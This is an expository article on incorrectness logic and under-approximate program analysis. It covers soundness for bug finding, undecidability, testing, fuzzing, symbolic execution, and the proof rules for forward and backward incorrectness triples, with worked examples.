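# Under-approximate reasoning and incorrectness logic: bug finding that reports only real failures

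## What does it mean to find bugs without false alarms?

Program analysis is the branch of computer science that works out what a program can do, usually by using another program to examine its code. Most of its theory concerns verification, which means proving that a program can never fail in some specified way, such as by dividing by zero or using memory it has already released. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare independently published the first formal systems for such proofs in the late 1960s. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023) lists among the successes of this approach Astrée, a tool that proves the absence of run-time errors in millions of lines of safety-critical C code. But a verifier usually has to allow for more behaviour than the program has, so it also warns of failures that cannot happen. Professional programmers find these false alarms distracting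 and are wary of tools that produce many of them.

Under-approximate reasoning, by contrast, considers only behaviour that the program really has, so every failure it reports can occur, but it misses some failures. Peter O'Hearn, a computer scientist then at Facebook and University College London, published a logic for this kind of reasoning in 2020 and called it incorrectness logic. O'Hearn's motive was partly practical. Le (2023), in *Incorrectness Logic and Underapproximation*, quotes O'Hearn's first axiom for a bug-catching tool at scale, "Don't Spam the Developers!"

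### States and approximations

A program state records the value that each variable holds at one moment. In the state [x ↦ 3, y ↦ 0], for example, x holds 3 and y holds 0. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, a lecture course, work with a program of one line, in which the sign := gives a variable a new value:

`if x is even then y := 42`

Suppose y starts at 0 and x is any integer. If x is even, the program ends with y at 42. If x is odd, y stays at 0. The program can therefore end in the states [x ↦ 0, y ↦ 42], [x ↦ 1, y ↦ 0], [x ↦ 2, y ↦ 42], [x ↦ 3, y ↦ 0] and so on, with the same pattern for negative x.

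This set is written post(c)p, where c is the program and p is a condition on the starting state. It contains exactly the states that c can reach from some state satisfying p. Here p is "y = 0", and post(c)p consists of the states in which either x is even and y is 42, or x is odd and y is 0.

The exact set is easy to write down for one line of code but seldom for a long program with loops, so an analyser uses a simpler description. An over-approximation includes every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. In the example, "y is 0 or 42" is an over-approximation because it drops the connection between y and x. An under-approximation contains only reachable states but may omit some. "x is even and y is 42" is an under-approximation because it leaves out the odd inputs.

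| Final state | Reachable from y = 0? | Fits "y is 0 or 42"? | Fits "x is even and y is 42"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = 42 | yes | yes | yes |
| x = 3, y = 0 | yes | yes | no |
| x = 3, y = 42 | no | yes | no |
| x = 2, y = 7 | no | no | no |

If we add a second line to the program that stops with an error when x is odd and y is 42, no run can trigger the error. An analyser that has kept only the over-approximation "y is 0 or 42" cannot rule the error out, so it issues a warning, which is a false alarm, or false positive. If the second line instead divides 100 by y, the program fails for every odd x. The over-approximation catches this failure. An analyser that has kept only "x is even and y is 42" does not report it, which makes the division a missed bug, or false negative. If it had kept the odd inputs instead, it would have correctly reported the division. An under-approximating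 analyser may keep any part of the program's behaviour, because the choice affects which bugs it misses but never makes a report false.

Some descriptions are neither over-approximations nor under-approximations. Bruni and Gori test their students with "y = 42", a harmless-looking summary of what the program does. It includes the unreachable state [x ↦ 1, y ↦ 42] and omits the reachable state [x ↦ 1, y ↦ 0], so it could produce both false alarms and missed bugs.

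Two notations express these ideas as provable claims. A Hoare triple {p} c {q} means that post(c)p ⊆ q, so every state that c reaches from p satisfies q. An incorrectness triple [p] c [q] reverses the inclusion to q ⊆ post(c)p, so every state in q is one that c can reach from p. In the example, {y = 0} c {y = 0 or y = 42} and [y = 0] c [y = 42 and x is even] both hold, but swapping their final conditions would make both false. The conditions in a Hoare triple are called the precondition and postcondition, and O'Hearn calls their counterparts the presumption and result. O'Hearn also labels the result with an exit condition, ok for a normal end and er for an error, so [p] c [er: q] means that c, started from p, can fail in every state that q describes.

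### Two meanings of "sound"

The word "sound" causes confusion in this field. Logicians call a system of deduction sound if it proves only truths, and Smaragdakis's *From Soundiness to Soundness* applies the same definition to program analysis, so that an analysis is sound if everything it claims is true. What "sound" means in practice then depends on what a reader takes the analysis to claim. A verifier's output amounts to the claim that no failures remain, so a sound verifier misses none, though it may raise false alarms. A sound bug finder raises no false alarms but may miss many failures, because its output claims only that the listed failures are real.

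Two papers at a June 2005 workshop used "soundness" in different senses. Xie, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, defined it as the ability to detect all possible errors of a certain class. Godefroid (2005), in *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)*, reserved the word for bugs that can actually occur, and argued that verification researchers should concentrate on finding those. Correnson and Steinhöfel (2023), in *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder*, distinguish the two senses as soundness for proofs and soundness for testing. They consider a bug finder sound if each report comes with a witness, meaning an input that makes the program fail when run. More broadly, a witness can be any input, run or proof that lets others check that a failure is real.

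Correnson and Steinhöfel point out that a tool that never reports anything is trivially sound in Godefroid's sense. (In terms of states, the empty set is an under-approximation of every program.) They therefore also want completeness, meaning that the tool should eventually find a witness if one exists. Neither a missed bug nor a false alarm is always the worse mistake. Xie and colleagues weighed missed bugs against computing time and the time that users spend on the tool's output. They expected analyses that miss nothing to be used mainly where one missed bug could be catastrophic.

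### Why presence is easier to settle than absence

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". This is slightly too strong, because a function that accepts only finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra discussed such exceptions in the same work. For programs in general, the theory of computation supports his remark, and for a more fundamental reason than a lack of time to run enough tests.

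Suppose a program accepts any natural number and fails on some of them. Running it to completion on each input in order may never find a failure, because the program might run forever on input 0 even if input 1 crashes it at once. A technique called dovetailing avoids this by limiting the number of steps in each attempt and working through every combination of input and step count. *Dovetailing* (2025), a set of notes on computability, does this with prime factors. The search counts up from 1 and, in each number's prime factorization, takes the exponent of 2 as the input and the exponent of 3 as the number of steps. For example, 12 is 2² × 3¹, so the search runs the program on input 2 for one step. If the program crashes on input 5 after three steps, the search finds this by the time it reaches 2⁵ × 3³ = 864.

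Each attempt is finite and the search eventually tries every combination, so it finds a failure whenever some run fails after finitely many steps. If no run does, the search never stops, and finding no failure in a million attempts doesn't prove that none exists. Computer scientists call the existence of such a failure semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure answers "yes" whenever a failure exists but may run forever otherwise.

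The absence of failures is not semi-decidable, meaning that no procedure can confirm every failure-free program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) presents the argument in terms of a gatekeeper who must approve or reject programs that an AI assistant writes, but it holds for programs from any author. Given a program M and an input w, one can build a new program that simulates M on w and deliberately fails if the simulation finishes. The new program is free of failures exactly when M runs forever on w, so a procedure that could confirm every failure-free program could also confirm every computation that never stops. A second procedure can confirm every computation that does stop by running it until it finishes. Alternating between the two procedures would therefore determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops, which no procedure can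 do.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops. If all programs are numbered and such an algorithm D existed, it would output "yes" when program m stops on input n and "no" otherwise. A program G could then take a number n, run D on program n with input n, loop forever if D outputs "yes", and stop if D outputs "no". Given its own number, G loops if D outputs "yes" and stops if D outputs "no", so D is wrong about G either way.

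Pérez-Acle also gives an example without self-reference. A program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and fails if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when the paper appeared in November 2026. The program ran for a million steps without failing, but that does not prove it is safe.

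Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that someone has to construct the hard cases on purpose. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends Turing's result to essentially every interesting question about what programs do. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) concludes from this that a tool that examines code without running it will, in general, produce either false positives or false negatives. With a time limit of T steps, a checker can find the answer by running the program for T steps, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend close to the whole limit on some programs.

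The asymmetry holds only for failures that a finite record can establish, such as a crash. If a program should answer but never does, no finite record establishes the failure, so proving it takes other methods. Leaks of secrets can also be hard to confirm. Suppose that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, and someone runs it twice with different secrets. If one run publishes another line and the other doesn't, no amount of waiting reveals whether the second run has stopped or is just slow. Pérez-Acle shows that no procedure can confirm all violations of this rule, and that none can confirm all compliant programs.

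### Testing and its relatives

Programmers used under-approximation long before it had a logic. An ordinary test runs the program on one chosen input and checks the outcome. Running the example from x = 4 and y = 0 leads to [x ↦ 4, y ↦ 42], which is only one member of post(c)p, and the test gives no information about the others. Formal methods researchers tended to look down on testing because it was so partial. Hoare came to regret this, and in a 2009 retrospective called it a "basic mistake" to have set up proof in opposition to testing. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness*, by Möller, O'Hearn and Hoare, takes its motto from that retrospective.

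Fuzzing automates the choice of inputs. A fuzzer such as AFL++ starts from a few sample inputs, changes them at random, runs the program on the results, and keeps any variant that reaches code no earlier input had reached. It reports a bug only when the program has actually crashed, so false alarms are rare. The bugs it misses depend heavily on the samples and on the conditions that guard the program's branches. Correnson and Steinhöfel give the example of a line that fails only if x equals a hash of y and z (a hash is a scrambled number computed from the other values). Random changes will almost never produce a matching triple. Users also cannot tell when fuzzing is finished and can only estimate the risk that a longer run would have found more bugs.

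Symbolic execution gets past many such guards by running the program on placeholders instead of numbers. In the even/odd example, let X stand for the initial value of x. At the `if`, the tool splits the run into two paths. On one, it records the condition "X is even" and sets y to 42; on the other, it records "X is odd" and leaves y at 0. Each path covers infinitely many inputs. If the next line divides by y, the tool passes the second path's condition to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, and gets back a failing input such as X = 1. Loops are the main obstacle because each extra pass creates a new path, and if the tool has to stop somewhere, it leaves the remaining paths unexplored.

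Microsoft's SAGE combines constraint solving with real executions to find security bugs. Godefroid (2012) explained in *Software Model Checking for Security* that the company cared about these bugs because many attacks arrive in files, Windows contains parsers for hundreds of file formats, and each security bulletin costs millions of dollars. Le notes that KLEE, another well-known symbolic executor, reports true bugs but needs the whole program and does not scale to the constant checking that large software companies want.

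Symbolic execution can reintroduce false alarms because the tool reasons about the program as well as running it. Dividing −5 by 2 in whole numbers gives −3 in Python and −2 in Java, so a tool that applied Java's rule to Python code could report a failing input on which nothing fails. Solvers also run out of time, and a tool that reports a bug without waiting for the solver's answer may be reporting a false alarm. Correnson and Steinhöfel cite work by Timotej Kapus and Cristian Cadar that exposed 20 distinct bugs in three symbolic bug finders. In response, Correnson and Steinhöfel built WiSE, a small symbolic bug finder for a toy language, with a machine-checked proof that all its reports are real and that it eventually finds a bug if one exists. This does not contradict Turing, because WiSE, like the dovetailing search, may never finish on a program without bugs.

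Bounded model checking simulates every execution of a program within limits set in advance. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) describes how CBMC, a checker for C programs, would handle a program that works on lists. The user picks a maximum list length S and a maximum number of steps D, and the checker simulates every execution on lists of up to S elements, stopping each after D steps. It can produce a counterexample for every bug it finds. If it finds none, the program is safe within those limits, which a handful of tests could not establish, but it may still have bugs that appear only on lists of more than S elements.

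Programmers reason more loosely than any of these tools. O'Hearn's opening example is someone who asks whether a program will crash on a large string, without thinking of a particular string. An incorrectness triple can express such a claim about a whole class of states, and the logic has rules for deriving it from the code. According to Möller and colleagues, the same logic can represent traditional testing, symbolic execution, and analyses that summarise each component of a program separately.

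## How does incorrectness logic prove that a failure can happen?

A proof in incorrectness logic establishes which states each single command can reach, then joins these claims until they cover a run that ends in an error. The triple used in these proofs is older than the logic. De Vries and Koutavas (2011) introduced it in *Reverse Hoare Logic* to specify programs such as an array shuffle, rather than to find bugs. A Hoare triple can require the output to be a permutation of the input, but a sorting program also meets that requirement. A better specification for a shuffle requires every permutation to be a possible output. Hoare triples express this badly because they cover every starting state, while the requirement concerns every final state. A real shuffle also takes its choices from a stream of random numbers, so the Hoare triple would have to list which stream produces which permutation,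 and a different algorithm would need a different list.

De Vries and Koutavas therefore reversed the triple. In O'Hearn's notation, their specification is [a = α] shuffle(a) [a is a permutation of α]. It holds if the program can turn the array α into each of its permutations, and it doesn't mention random numbers.

O'Hearn came to the same triple later, through work on bug finding. He acknowledges that de Vries and Koutavas came first and says he was amazed that the two logics had almost the same rules. Cousot (2024) reproduces the page where he says this in *Is Peter Correct or Incorrect?*, a set of slides for an event in O'Hearn's honour. O'Hearn took the coincidence as a sign that the rules are natural, perhaps even inevitable. His *Incorrectness logic* mainly added a second kind of result, for runs that end in an error, which connected the logic to bugs.

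### What a triple claims

The triple [p] c [e: q] holds when q ⊆ post(c)p, where post(c)p contains only the states that c can reach from p with exit condition e. Every state in q must therefore be reachable from at least one state in p by a run of c that ends with e. Some runs of c may never stop, as long as the runs that do stop reach all of q. De Vries and Koutavas give the example of a loop that on each pass either adds 1 to x or switches off a flag, and ends once the flag is off. Starting from x = 0, the loop can end with x at any natural number, so the triple that claims this is true even though the loop can also run forever.

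*Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse* (Brotherston, Le and colleagues, 2025) also studies a weaker, "partial" reading, in which a triple counts as true if the program can run forever from some state in p. That reading would be a poor basis for bug reports, because a program that hangs before reaching a faulty line would count as able to fail there.

Under this definition, the empty set under-approximates every program, so [p] c [er: false] is true even if c never fails. A proof of failure must therefore end in a result that at least one state satisfies. The result must also mention every variable that matters. For example, x := y; z := x always leaves z equal to y, but [true] x := y; z := x [ok: z = y] is false because "z = y" includes states in which x has some other value, and the program cannot reach those. The result "x = y and z = y" is correct.

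O'Hearn's small programming language has assignment, the command error(), and a test, b?, which lets a run continue only if b is true. The program c₁; c₂ runs c₁ and then c₂, c₁ + c₂ runs either c₁ or c₂, and c⋆ runs c zero or more times. These are enough to build the usual constructs. For example, `if b then c` is short for (b?; c) + (not b)?, and `while b do c` is short for (b?; c)⋆; (not b)?.

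### The rules for single commands

Floyd's rule for assignment works forwards. It gives the old value of x a name, x′, and records how the new value depends on it:

[p] x := a [ok: there is an x′ such that p[x′/x] and x = a[x′/x]]

Here p[x′/x] stands for p with x′ in place of x. If p is "x = 5" and the command is x := x + 1, the result is "there is an x′ such that x′ = 5 and x = x′ + 1", which simplifies to x = 6. The rule describes exactly the states the assignment can reach, so it is correct for both over-approximation and under-approximation.

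Hoare's assignment rule, which works backwards, fails in incorrectness logic. Under that rule, q holds after x := a if q held beforehand with a in place of x. Bruni and Gori apply it to x := 42, with "x = y" as q. Putting 42 in place of x turns q into "42 = y", so the rule would yield [y = 42] x := 42 [ok: x = y]. But "x = y" includes the state [x ↦ 3, y ↦ 3], and no run of x := 42 leaves x at 3. The rule guarantees that every final state satisfies q, which is what a Hoare triple needs, but not that every state satisfying q can be a final state. De Vries and Koutavas give a more extreme counterexample, where the rule yields [true] x := 2 [ok: true], which means that setting x to 2 can produce any state.

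A test keeps the states that pass it, so [p] b? [ok: p and b] holds. The command error() changes no variable and stops the program, so [p] error() [er: p] holds. Its only valid result for a normal exit is "false".

### The rules for combining commands

Sequencing needs two rules because the first command may fail. If [p] c₁ [ok: r] and [r] c₂ [e: q] hold, then [p] c₁; c₂ [e: q] holds. If [p] c₁ [er: q] holds, then [p] c₁; c₂ [er: q] holds, because c₂ never runs after an error. The program error(); x := y therefore fails from any starting state and leaves that state unchanged, and a proof of this can ignore the assignment.

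The first of these rules also shows why a logic of failure needs triples for successful runs. Under-approximation must hold at every step on the way to the error. If the intermediate assertion r included states that c₁ cannot reach, and c₂ failed only from those states, the combined triple would be a false alarm.

A triple that holds for either branch of a choice c₁ + c₂ also holds for the whole choice, so a proof needs to cover only one branch. For example, when the program error() + x := y starts from y = v, one proof follows the left branch to [er: y = v], and a separate proof follows the right branch to [ok: x = y = v]. The corresponding Hoare rule requires a proof for both branches, because a program is safe only if both branches are.

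The disjunction rule combines separate findings. From [p₁] c [e: q₁] and [p₂] c [e: q₂], one can infer [p₁ or p₂] c [e: q₁ or q₂].

The rule of consequence lets one infer [p] c [e: q] from a proved triple [p′] c [e: q′] whenever p′ implies p and q implies q′. The presumption may become weaker, admitting more starting states, and the result may become stronger, describing fewer final states. In Hoare logic both implications point the other way. The reversal follows from the definition of a triple, because adding starting states never makes a reachable state unreachable, and any subset of reachable states contains only reachable states. Because the presumption can be weakened, it may include inputs on which the program works correctly. Other logics address this problem with backward triples.

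A rule for "and" to match the one for "or" would be unsound. Bruni and Gori leave the proof as an exam question, but a one-line program is enough to show it. Both [x = 1] x := 0 [ok: x = 0] and [x = 2] x := 0 [ok: x = 0] are true. Joining them with "and" would give [x = 1 and x = 2] x := 0 [ok: x = 0], which is false because no state satisfies the presumption, so the program cannot reach x = 0 from it. In the original triples, the program reaches the same final state from different starting states, and the conjunction rules out both. The rule is harmless in Hoare logic, where a triple is true if no state satisfies its precondition.

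### Two ways through a loop

Loops have two simple rules and one powerful one. Since c⋆ can run c zero times, [p] c⋆ [ok: p] always holds. The unrolling rule lets one infer [p] c⋆ [e: q] from [p] c⋆; c [e: q], because running c some number of times and then once more is still running it some number of times. Möller and colleagues explain that de Vries and Koutavas left out unrolling because their other rules could already prove every true triple. O'Hearn included it because it leads directly to a rule for bounded model checking.

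The powerful rule for loops is the backwards variant, which uses a family of assertions p(0), p(1), p(2) and so on, one for each number of passes. If [p(n)] c [ok: p(n + 1)] holds for every n, then [p(0)] c⋆ [ok: p(n) for some n] follows. The name comes from ordinary termination proofs, where a variant is a quantity that shrinks with each pass. Here n grows with each pass, so it shrinks only when one traces the run backwards.

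Now take this program:

`x := 0; (x := x + 1)⋆; if x = 242 then error()`

The program can fail because the loop may run exactly 242 times. To prove this by unrolling, we start with the loop and write c for x := x + 1.

| Step | Triple | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [x = 0] c⋆ [ok: x = 0] | zero passes |
| 2 | [x = 0] c [ok: x = 1] | assignment |
| 3 | [x = 0] c⋆; c [ok: x = 1] | sequencing, from steps 1 and 2 |
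| 4 | [x = 0] c⋆ [ok: x = 1] | unrolling, from step 3 |

Steps 2 to 4 add one pass through the loop. Repeating them from x = 1 gives [x = 0] c⋆ [ok: x = 2], and 242 rounds in all give [x = 0] c⋆ [ok: x = 242]. Each round takes three steps, so with the first line, the proof for the loop takes 727 steps.

The rest is short. The assignment rule gives [true] x := 0 [ok: x = 0] for the first command. At the `if`, the test gives [x = 242] (x = 242)? [ok: x = 242], and the rule for errors gives [x = 242] error() [er: x = 242]. Sequencing joins these two, and the choice rule extends the joined triple to the whole `if` while ignoring the branch on which x is something else. Sequencing the three parts of the program then yields

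[true] x := 0; (x := x + 1)⋆; if x = 242 then error() [er: x = 242]

The backwards variant rule replaces the 727 steps with three. Let p(n) be "x = n". A single use of the assignment rule proves [x = n] x := x + 1 [ok: x = n + 1] for a symbolic n. The backwards variant rule then gives [x = 0] c⋆ [ok: x = n for some n], which amounts to [ok: x ≥ 0], and the consequence rule narrows this to [ok: x = 242]. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

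If the program tested for 242 million instead, unrolling would take about 726 million steps, and the backwards variant would still take three. An analyser that unrolls each loop five times would miss the bug in either version. The result x ≥ 0 can also be reused. It covers every value the loop can produce, so a later test for x = 1,000 would need no new proof about the loop.

A person or a tool has to supply the family p(n), however. Möller and colleagues do not expect people to do it and hope that tools will infer the family. Takhar and Roy write in *Incorrectness Proofs with Underapproximation Invariants* that finding p(n) has been hard to automate, so tools based on the logic unroll loops a fixed number of times, which works well for shallow bugs but poorly for deep ones.

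Verifiers handle loops with invariants, which are assertions that every pass preserves. For the loop above, "x ≥ 0" is an invariant, and it proves the Hoare triple {x = 0} c⋆ {x ≥ 0}. This invariant is of no use for under-approximation, because even the claim for a single pass, [x ≥ 0] x := x + 1 [ok: x ≥ 0], is false. A pass can end at x = 0 only if it starts at x = −1, which the precondition excludes. Takhar and Roy propose a different kind of invariant, which has to hold on only some of the program's runs. It gives partial proofs, but Takhar and Roy identify conditions under which a partial proof guarantees full incorrectness. On their own suite of 106 faulty programs, their prover established the fault in 97, compared with 69 for the best existing tool they tried. Brotherston and colleagues instead unroll the loop and let the proof refer back to one of its earlier steps, with a check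 on the whole proof that excludes invalid circular arguments.

### Forgetting paths

An analyser usually describes the program's possible states as a list of alternatives, or disjuncts, often one for each path through the code. Twenty `if` statements in a row can produce over a million disjuncts. Incorrectness logic allows the analyser to delete some of them. From [p] c [e: q or r], the rule of consequence gives [p] c [e: q], because q implies "q or r". Every state in q is still reachable, so deleting r may make the analyser miss some bugs but cannot make a report false.

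A verifier cannot drop paths, since a dropped path might be the one that fails, but it can save effort by forgetting information along each path. A bug finder can drop paths but must remember the information along the ones that remain. O'Hearn draws this contrast in a slide that Bruni and Gori reproduce. In the even/odd program from the previous section, a verifier may keep only "y is 0 or 42", while a bug finder may keep only "y = 42 and x is even".

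*Keynote Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* gives figures for this trade-off on a codebase of several hundred thousand lines. The tool was Infer.Pulse, a C++ analyser that *U-Turn* (2025) names among those inspired by incorrectness logic. With a limit of 20 disjuncts, it ran 2.75 times as fast as with a limit of 50 and found 97% of the issues that the higher limit found. This suggests that the extra paths allowed by the higher limit contributed little in this case, but the comparison covers only one codebase and does not measure how many bugs both settings missed.

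Symbolic executors such as KLEE and SAGE sometimes replace a symbolic value that is hard to reason about with a concrete number, and the rule that allows shrinking the result also permits this. For example, if an analyser has established only that y is a perfect square, and its solver handles squares poorly, it can continue with y = 49. Since 49 is a perfect square, the new description covers part of the old one.

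### How one triple refutes another

An incorrectness triple under-approximates the set post(c)p and a Hoare triple over-approximates it, so a proof of one kind constrains proofs of the other. O'Hearn states this as two principles. Let [u] c [u′] be an incorrectness triple and {o} c {o′} a Hoare triple, with u for "under" and o for "over", and suppose u implies o.

The principle of agreement is that if both triples are true, u′ implies o′. The proof takes one line:

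u′ ⊆ post(c)u ⊆ post(c)o ⊆ o′

The first inclusion is the meaning of the incorrectness triple, the second holds because o allows every starting state that u allows, and the third is the meaning of the Hoare triple. A correctly verified program therefore has no counterexample for a bug finder to prove.

The principle of denial is the same argument in reverse. If the incorrectness triple is true and u′ does not imply o′, the Hoare triple is false. Suppose a programmer believes that the loop above never takes x past 100, written {x = 0} c⋆ {x ≤ 100}. The triple [x = 0] c⋆ [ok: x = 242] refutes this belief, whatever else the loop might do, because 242 is greater than 100. Denial also applies to errors. The claim that a program never fails means that "false" over-approximates its error states, and the triple proved above, which ends in [er: x = 242], refutes that claim for the example program.

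Failing to prove a Hoare triple is much weaker evidence of a bug than refuting it. A verifier may fail because it has not found the right invariant, which causes many false alarms. Refuting the triple requires a proof that the program can start in a state that satisfies the precondition and reach one that violates the postcondition.

### What the rules can and cannot prove

O'Hearn's rules are sound, meaning that every triple they prove is true. The soundness proof has a case for each rule. For sequencing, the triple for c₂ guarantees that c₂ can reach any state in the final result q from some state in r, and the triple for c₁ guarantees that c₁ can reach that state in r from some state in p, so a complete run exists. For the backwards variant, any state in p(n) can be traced back through p(n − 1), p(n − 2) and so on, reaching a state in p(0) after n steps. Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues (2025),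 in *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning*, formalised their extended version of the logic and all its theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

O'Hearn proved that the rules are also complete, meaning that every true triple has a proof, provided that its assertions depend on only finitely many variables. The argument considers each way of building a program. The rules for single commands already describe exactly what is reachable, and the consequence rule can shrink this to any smaller result. For a choice, the reachable states are those that either branch can reach, so the disjunction rule covers them. For a loop that exits normally, let p(n) be the set of states reachable from p by running the body n times. Applying the backwards variant rule to this family yields every state that the loop can reach. If the loop fails, it does so after some number of successful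 passes, so the proof deals with those passes and then adds the failing one.

This seems to conflict with the fact that no algorithm can settle every question about what programs do. *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* (Lee and Nakazawa, 2025) shows where the difficulty lies, using the command skip, which does nothing. The triple [A] skip [ok: true] means that every state is reachable from A by doing nothing, which is true exactly when A holds in every state. If A can be any statement of arithmetic, a system that proved all true triples would prove all true statements of arithmetic, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system with mechanically checkable proofs can do that.

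O'Hearn's theorem avoids the contradiction because it assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether one assertion implies another. To prove [A] skip [ok: true], one can start from [A] skip [ok: A], but the rule of consequence allows replacing A with "true" in the result only if "true" implies A. Whether it does is the original question about arithmetic, which the oracle answers. Completeness that relies on such an oracle is called relative, after Stephen Cook's work on Hoare logic. It shows that no rule about programs is missing, but deciding whether one assertion implies another is still uncomputable.

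The theorem leaves open whether an ordinary formula can describe every set of reachable states. O'Hearn avoided this problem by letting an assertion be any suitable set of states, while de Vries and Koutavas allowed infinitely long formulas. *Incorrectness Separation Logic with Arrays and Pointer Arithmetic* (2025) contrasts these two approaches. Lee and Nakazawa observe that an algorithm can replace the oracle if the assertions are simple enough, as with certain descriptions of computer memory that involve no arithmetic. A practical analyser uses a constraint solver instead. If it abandons a step whenever the solver gives no answer, it can miss bugs, but this doesn't cause false alarms.

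A search can still eventually find any crash, because finding one only requires running the program on the right input for long enough. A triple, by contrast, is a claim about every state in its result, and there may be infinitely many.

Completeness also covers only claims that a triple can express, and a triple cannot express that an alarm is false. Cousot's *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation* (2023) gives the example of a factorial program that never finishes when its input is negative, so any warning about what happens afterwards on such an input is a false alarm. Hoare logic can prove this with the postcondition "false", which means that no final state is reachable. In incorrectness logic, the result "false" is true of every program, so it gives no information about this one. An analyst can use incorrectness logic to confirm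 real warnings, but needs Hoare logic, or an extension such as Cousot's, to dismiss false ones.

### What this adds to a test

A successful test is a small incorrectness proof. Running the even/odd program from x = 4 and y = 0 proves [x = 4 and y = 0] c [ok: x = 4 and y = 42], which has one state on each side. The triple [y = 0] c [ok: y = 42 and x is even] covers infinitely many such tests, and its proof is no longer than the program.

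Triples also fit together in a way that tests do not. A test of the first half of a program ends in one particular state, and a separate test of the second half helps only if it happened to start in that state. With triples, the match can be loose. The proof about the loop ended with x ≥ 0, and the proof about the `if` began with x = 242. Since 242 lies within x ≥ 0, consequence can shrink the first assertion to the second, and sequencing then joins the two proofs. In general, someone can attach a triple about later code if its presumption lies wholly within the set of states already known to be reachable. (In Hoare logic the fit is the other way round, and every state that might arrive must lie within the next precondition.)

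An analyser can therefore compute triples for a piece of code once, store them, and reuse them wherever that code runs, although programs that use memory and pointers need further rules. O'Hearn names a 2007 paper by Patrice Godefroid as a particular motivation. Godefroid did this for symbolic execution, computing under-approximate summaries of a program's parts so that the reasoning could scale to larger programs.

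## Does a proven failure tell you which inputs cause it?

An incorrectness triple proves that a failure can happen, but it may not show which inputs cause it, because its presumption may also include harmless ones. Ascari and colleagues illustrate this with a program from O'Hearn's paper:

`if x is even and y is odd then z := 42`

Suppose that ending with z at 42 counts as a failure. The triple [z = 11] c [z = 42 and x is even and y is odd] is true because the program can reach each of these final states by starting with z at 11 and the same x and y. But a run that starts with z at 11 and both x and y at 0 does not fail, since the value 11 plays no part in causing the bug.

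In this case you can still read the cause from the result, since the program never changes x or y. If two more lines reset x and y to 0, the result becomes "x = 0 and y = 0 and z = 42", and the cause appears in neither half of the triple.

Ascari and colleagues show that a result may have no single strongest presumption, so looking for the narrowest one doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example of x := 0, the presumptions "x = 1" and "x = 2" both work, but no state satisfies both.

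### Triples that start from the inputs

A backward triple ⟨p⟩ c ⟨q⟩ holds when every state in p has at least one run of c that ends in q. Equivalently, p ⊆ pre(c)q, where pre(c)q is the set of all states from which c can reach q. For O'Hearn's program, ⟨x is even and y is odd⟩ c ⟨z = 42⟩ is true, but ⟨z = 11⟩ c ⟨z = 42⟩ is false because the program leaves the state [x ↦ 0, y ↦ 0, z ↦ 11] unchanged.

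The incorrectness triple [x is even and y is odd] c [z = 42] is also false, for the opposite reason. Its result includes states where x is odd, which the program cannot reach from an even x. A backward triple can have such states in q, just as an incorrectness triple can have harmless states in p.

The rule of consequence changes direction accordingly and becomes the same as in Hoare logic. The triple ⟨p⟩ c ⟨q⟩ follows from ⟨p′⟩ c ⟨q′⟩ whenever p implies p′ and q′ implies q. The precondition may shrink, which only removes some inputs from the list of dangerous ones, and the postcondition may grow.

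The two kinds of triple still differ when a program can behave in more than one way. Suppose O'Hearn's program first sets x to an arbitrary integer. Then ⟨y is odd⟩ c ⟨z = 42⟩ holds, because some run picks an even x. The Hoare triple {y is odd} c {z = 42} fails, because another run may pick an odd x and leave z unchanged. If a program is deterministic and always stops, each starting state leads to exactly one final state, and the two triples mean the same thing.

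The idea behind backward triples is older than incorrectness logic; Hoare studied it in 1978 as a calculus of "possible correctness". Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva recount in *Outcome Logic* (2023) that Derek Dreyer and Ralf Jung suggested such triples to O'Hearn at a 2019 conference in Lisbon, and researchers now often call them Lisbon triples. O'Hearn chose forward triples because they suited how his team's analyser discarded paths.

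### Reasoning back from the error

Ascari and colleagues developed sufficient incorrectness logic, a full proof system for backward triples. A proof normally starts with a description of the error and works back towards the beginning of the program.

Hoare's assignment rule is unsound in incorrectness logic but sound for backward triples. Applied to x := 42 with the postcondition x = y, it gives ⟨y = 42⟩ x := 42 ⟨x = y⟩. Starting from any state in which y is 42, the program ends with x equal to y, and a backward triple doesn't require it to reach the other states that satisfy the postcondition.

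For a test, the precondition is "q and b", since only states that pass the test can continue. For a choice c₁ + c₂, the precondition is "p₁ or p₂", where p₁ covers inputs that can reach the error through c₁ and p₂ covers those that can reach it through c₂. The loop rule uses assertions q(0), q(1), q(2) and so on. If ⟨q(n + 1)⟩ c ⟨q(n)⟩ holds for every n, then ⟨q(n) for some n⟩ c⋆ ⟨q(0)⟩ follows.

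Consider again the program that counts upwards and fails at 242:

`x := 0; (x := x + 1)⋆; if x = 242 then error()`

The error occurs only if x = 242 just before the `if`. Let q(n) be "x = 242 − n", where n is the number of passes left. The assignment rule proves ⟨x = 242 − (n + 1)⟩ x := x + 1 ⟨x = 242 − n⟩, and the loop rule then gives ⟨x ≤ 242⟩ c⋆ ⟨x = 242⟩. Applying the assignment rule to x := 0 replaces "x ≤ 242" with "0 ≤ 242", which is always true. The whole program therefore satisfies ⟨true⟩ … ⟨er: x = 242⟩, meaning it can fail from every starting state.

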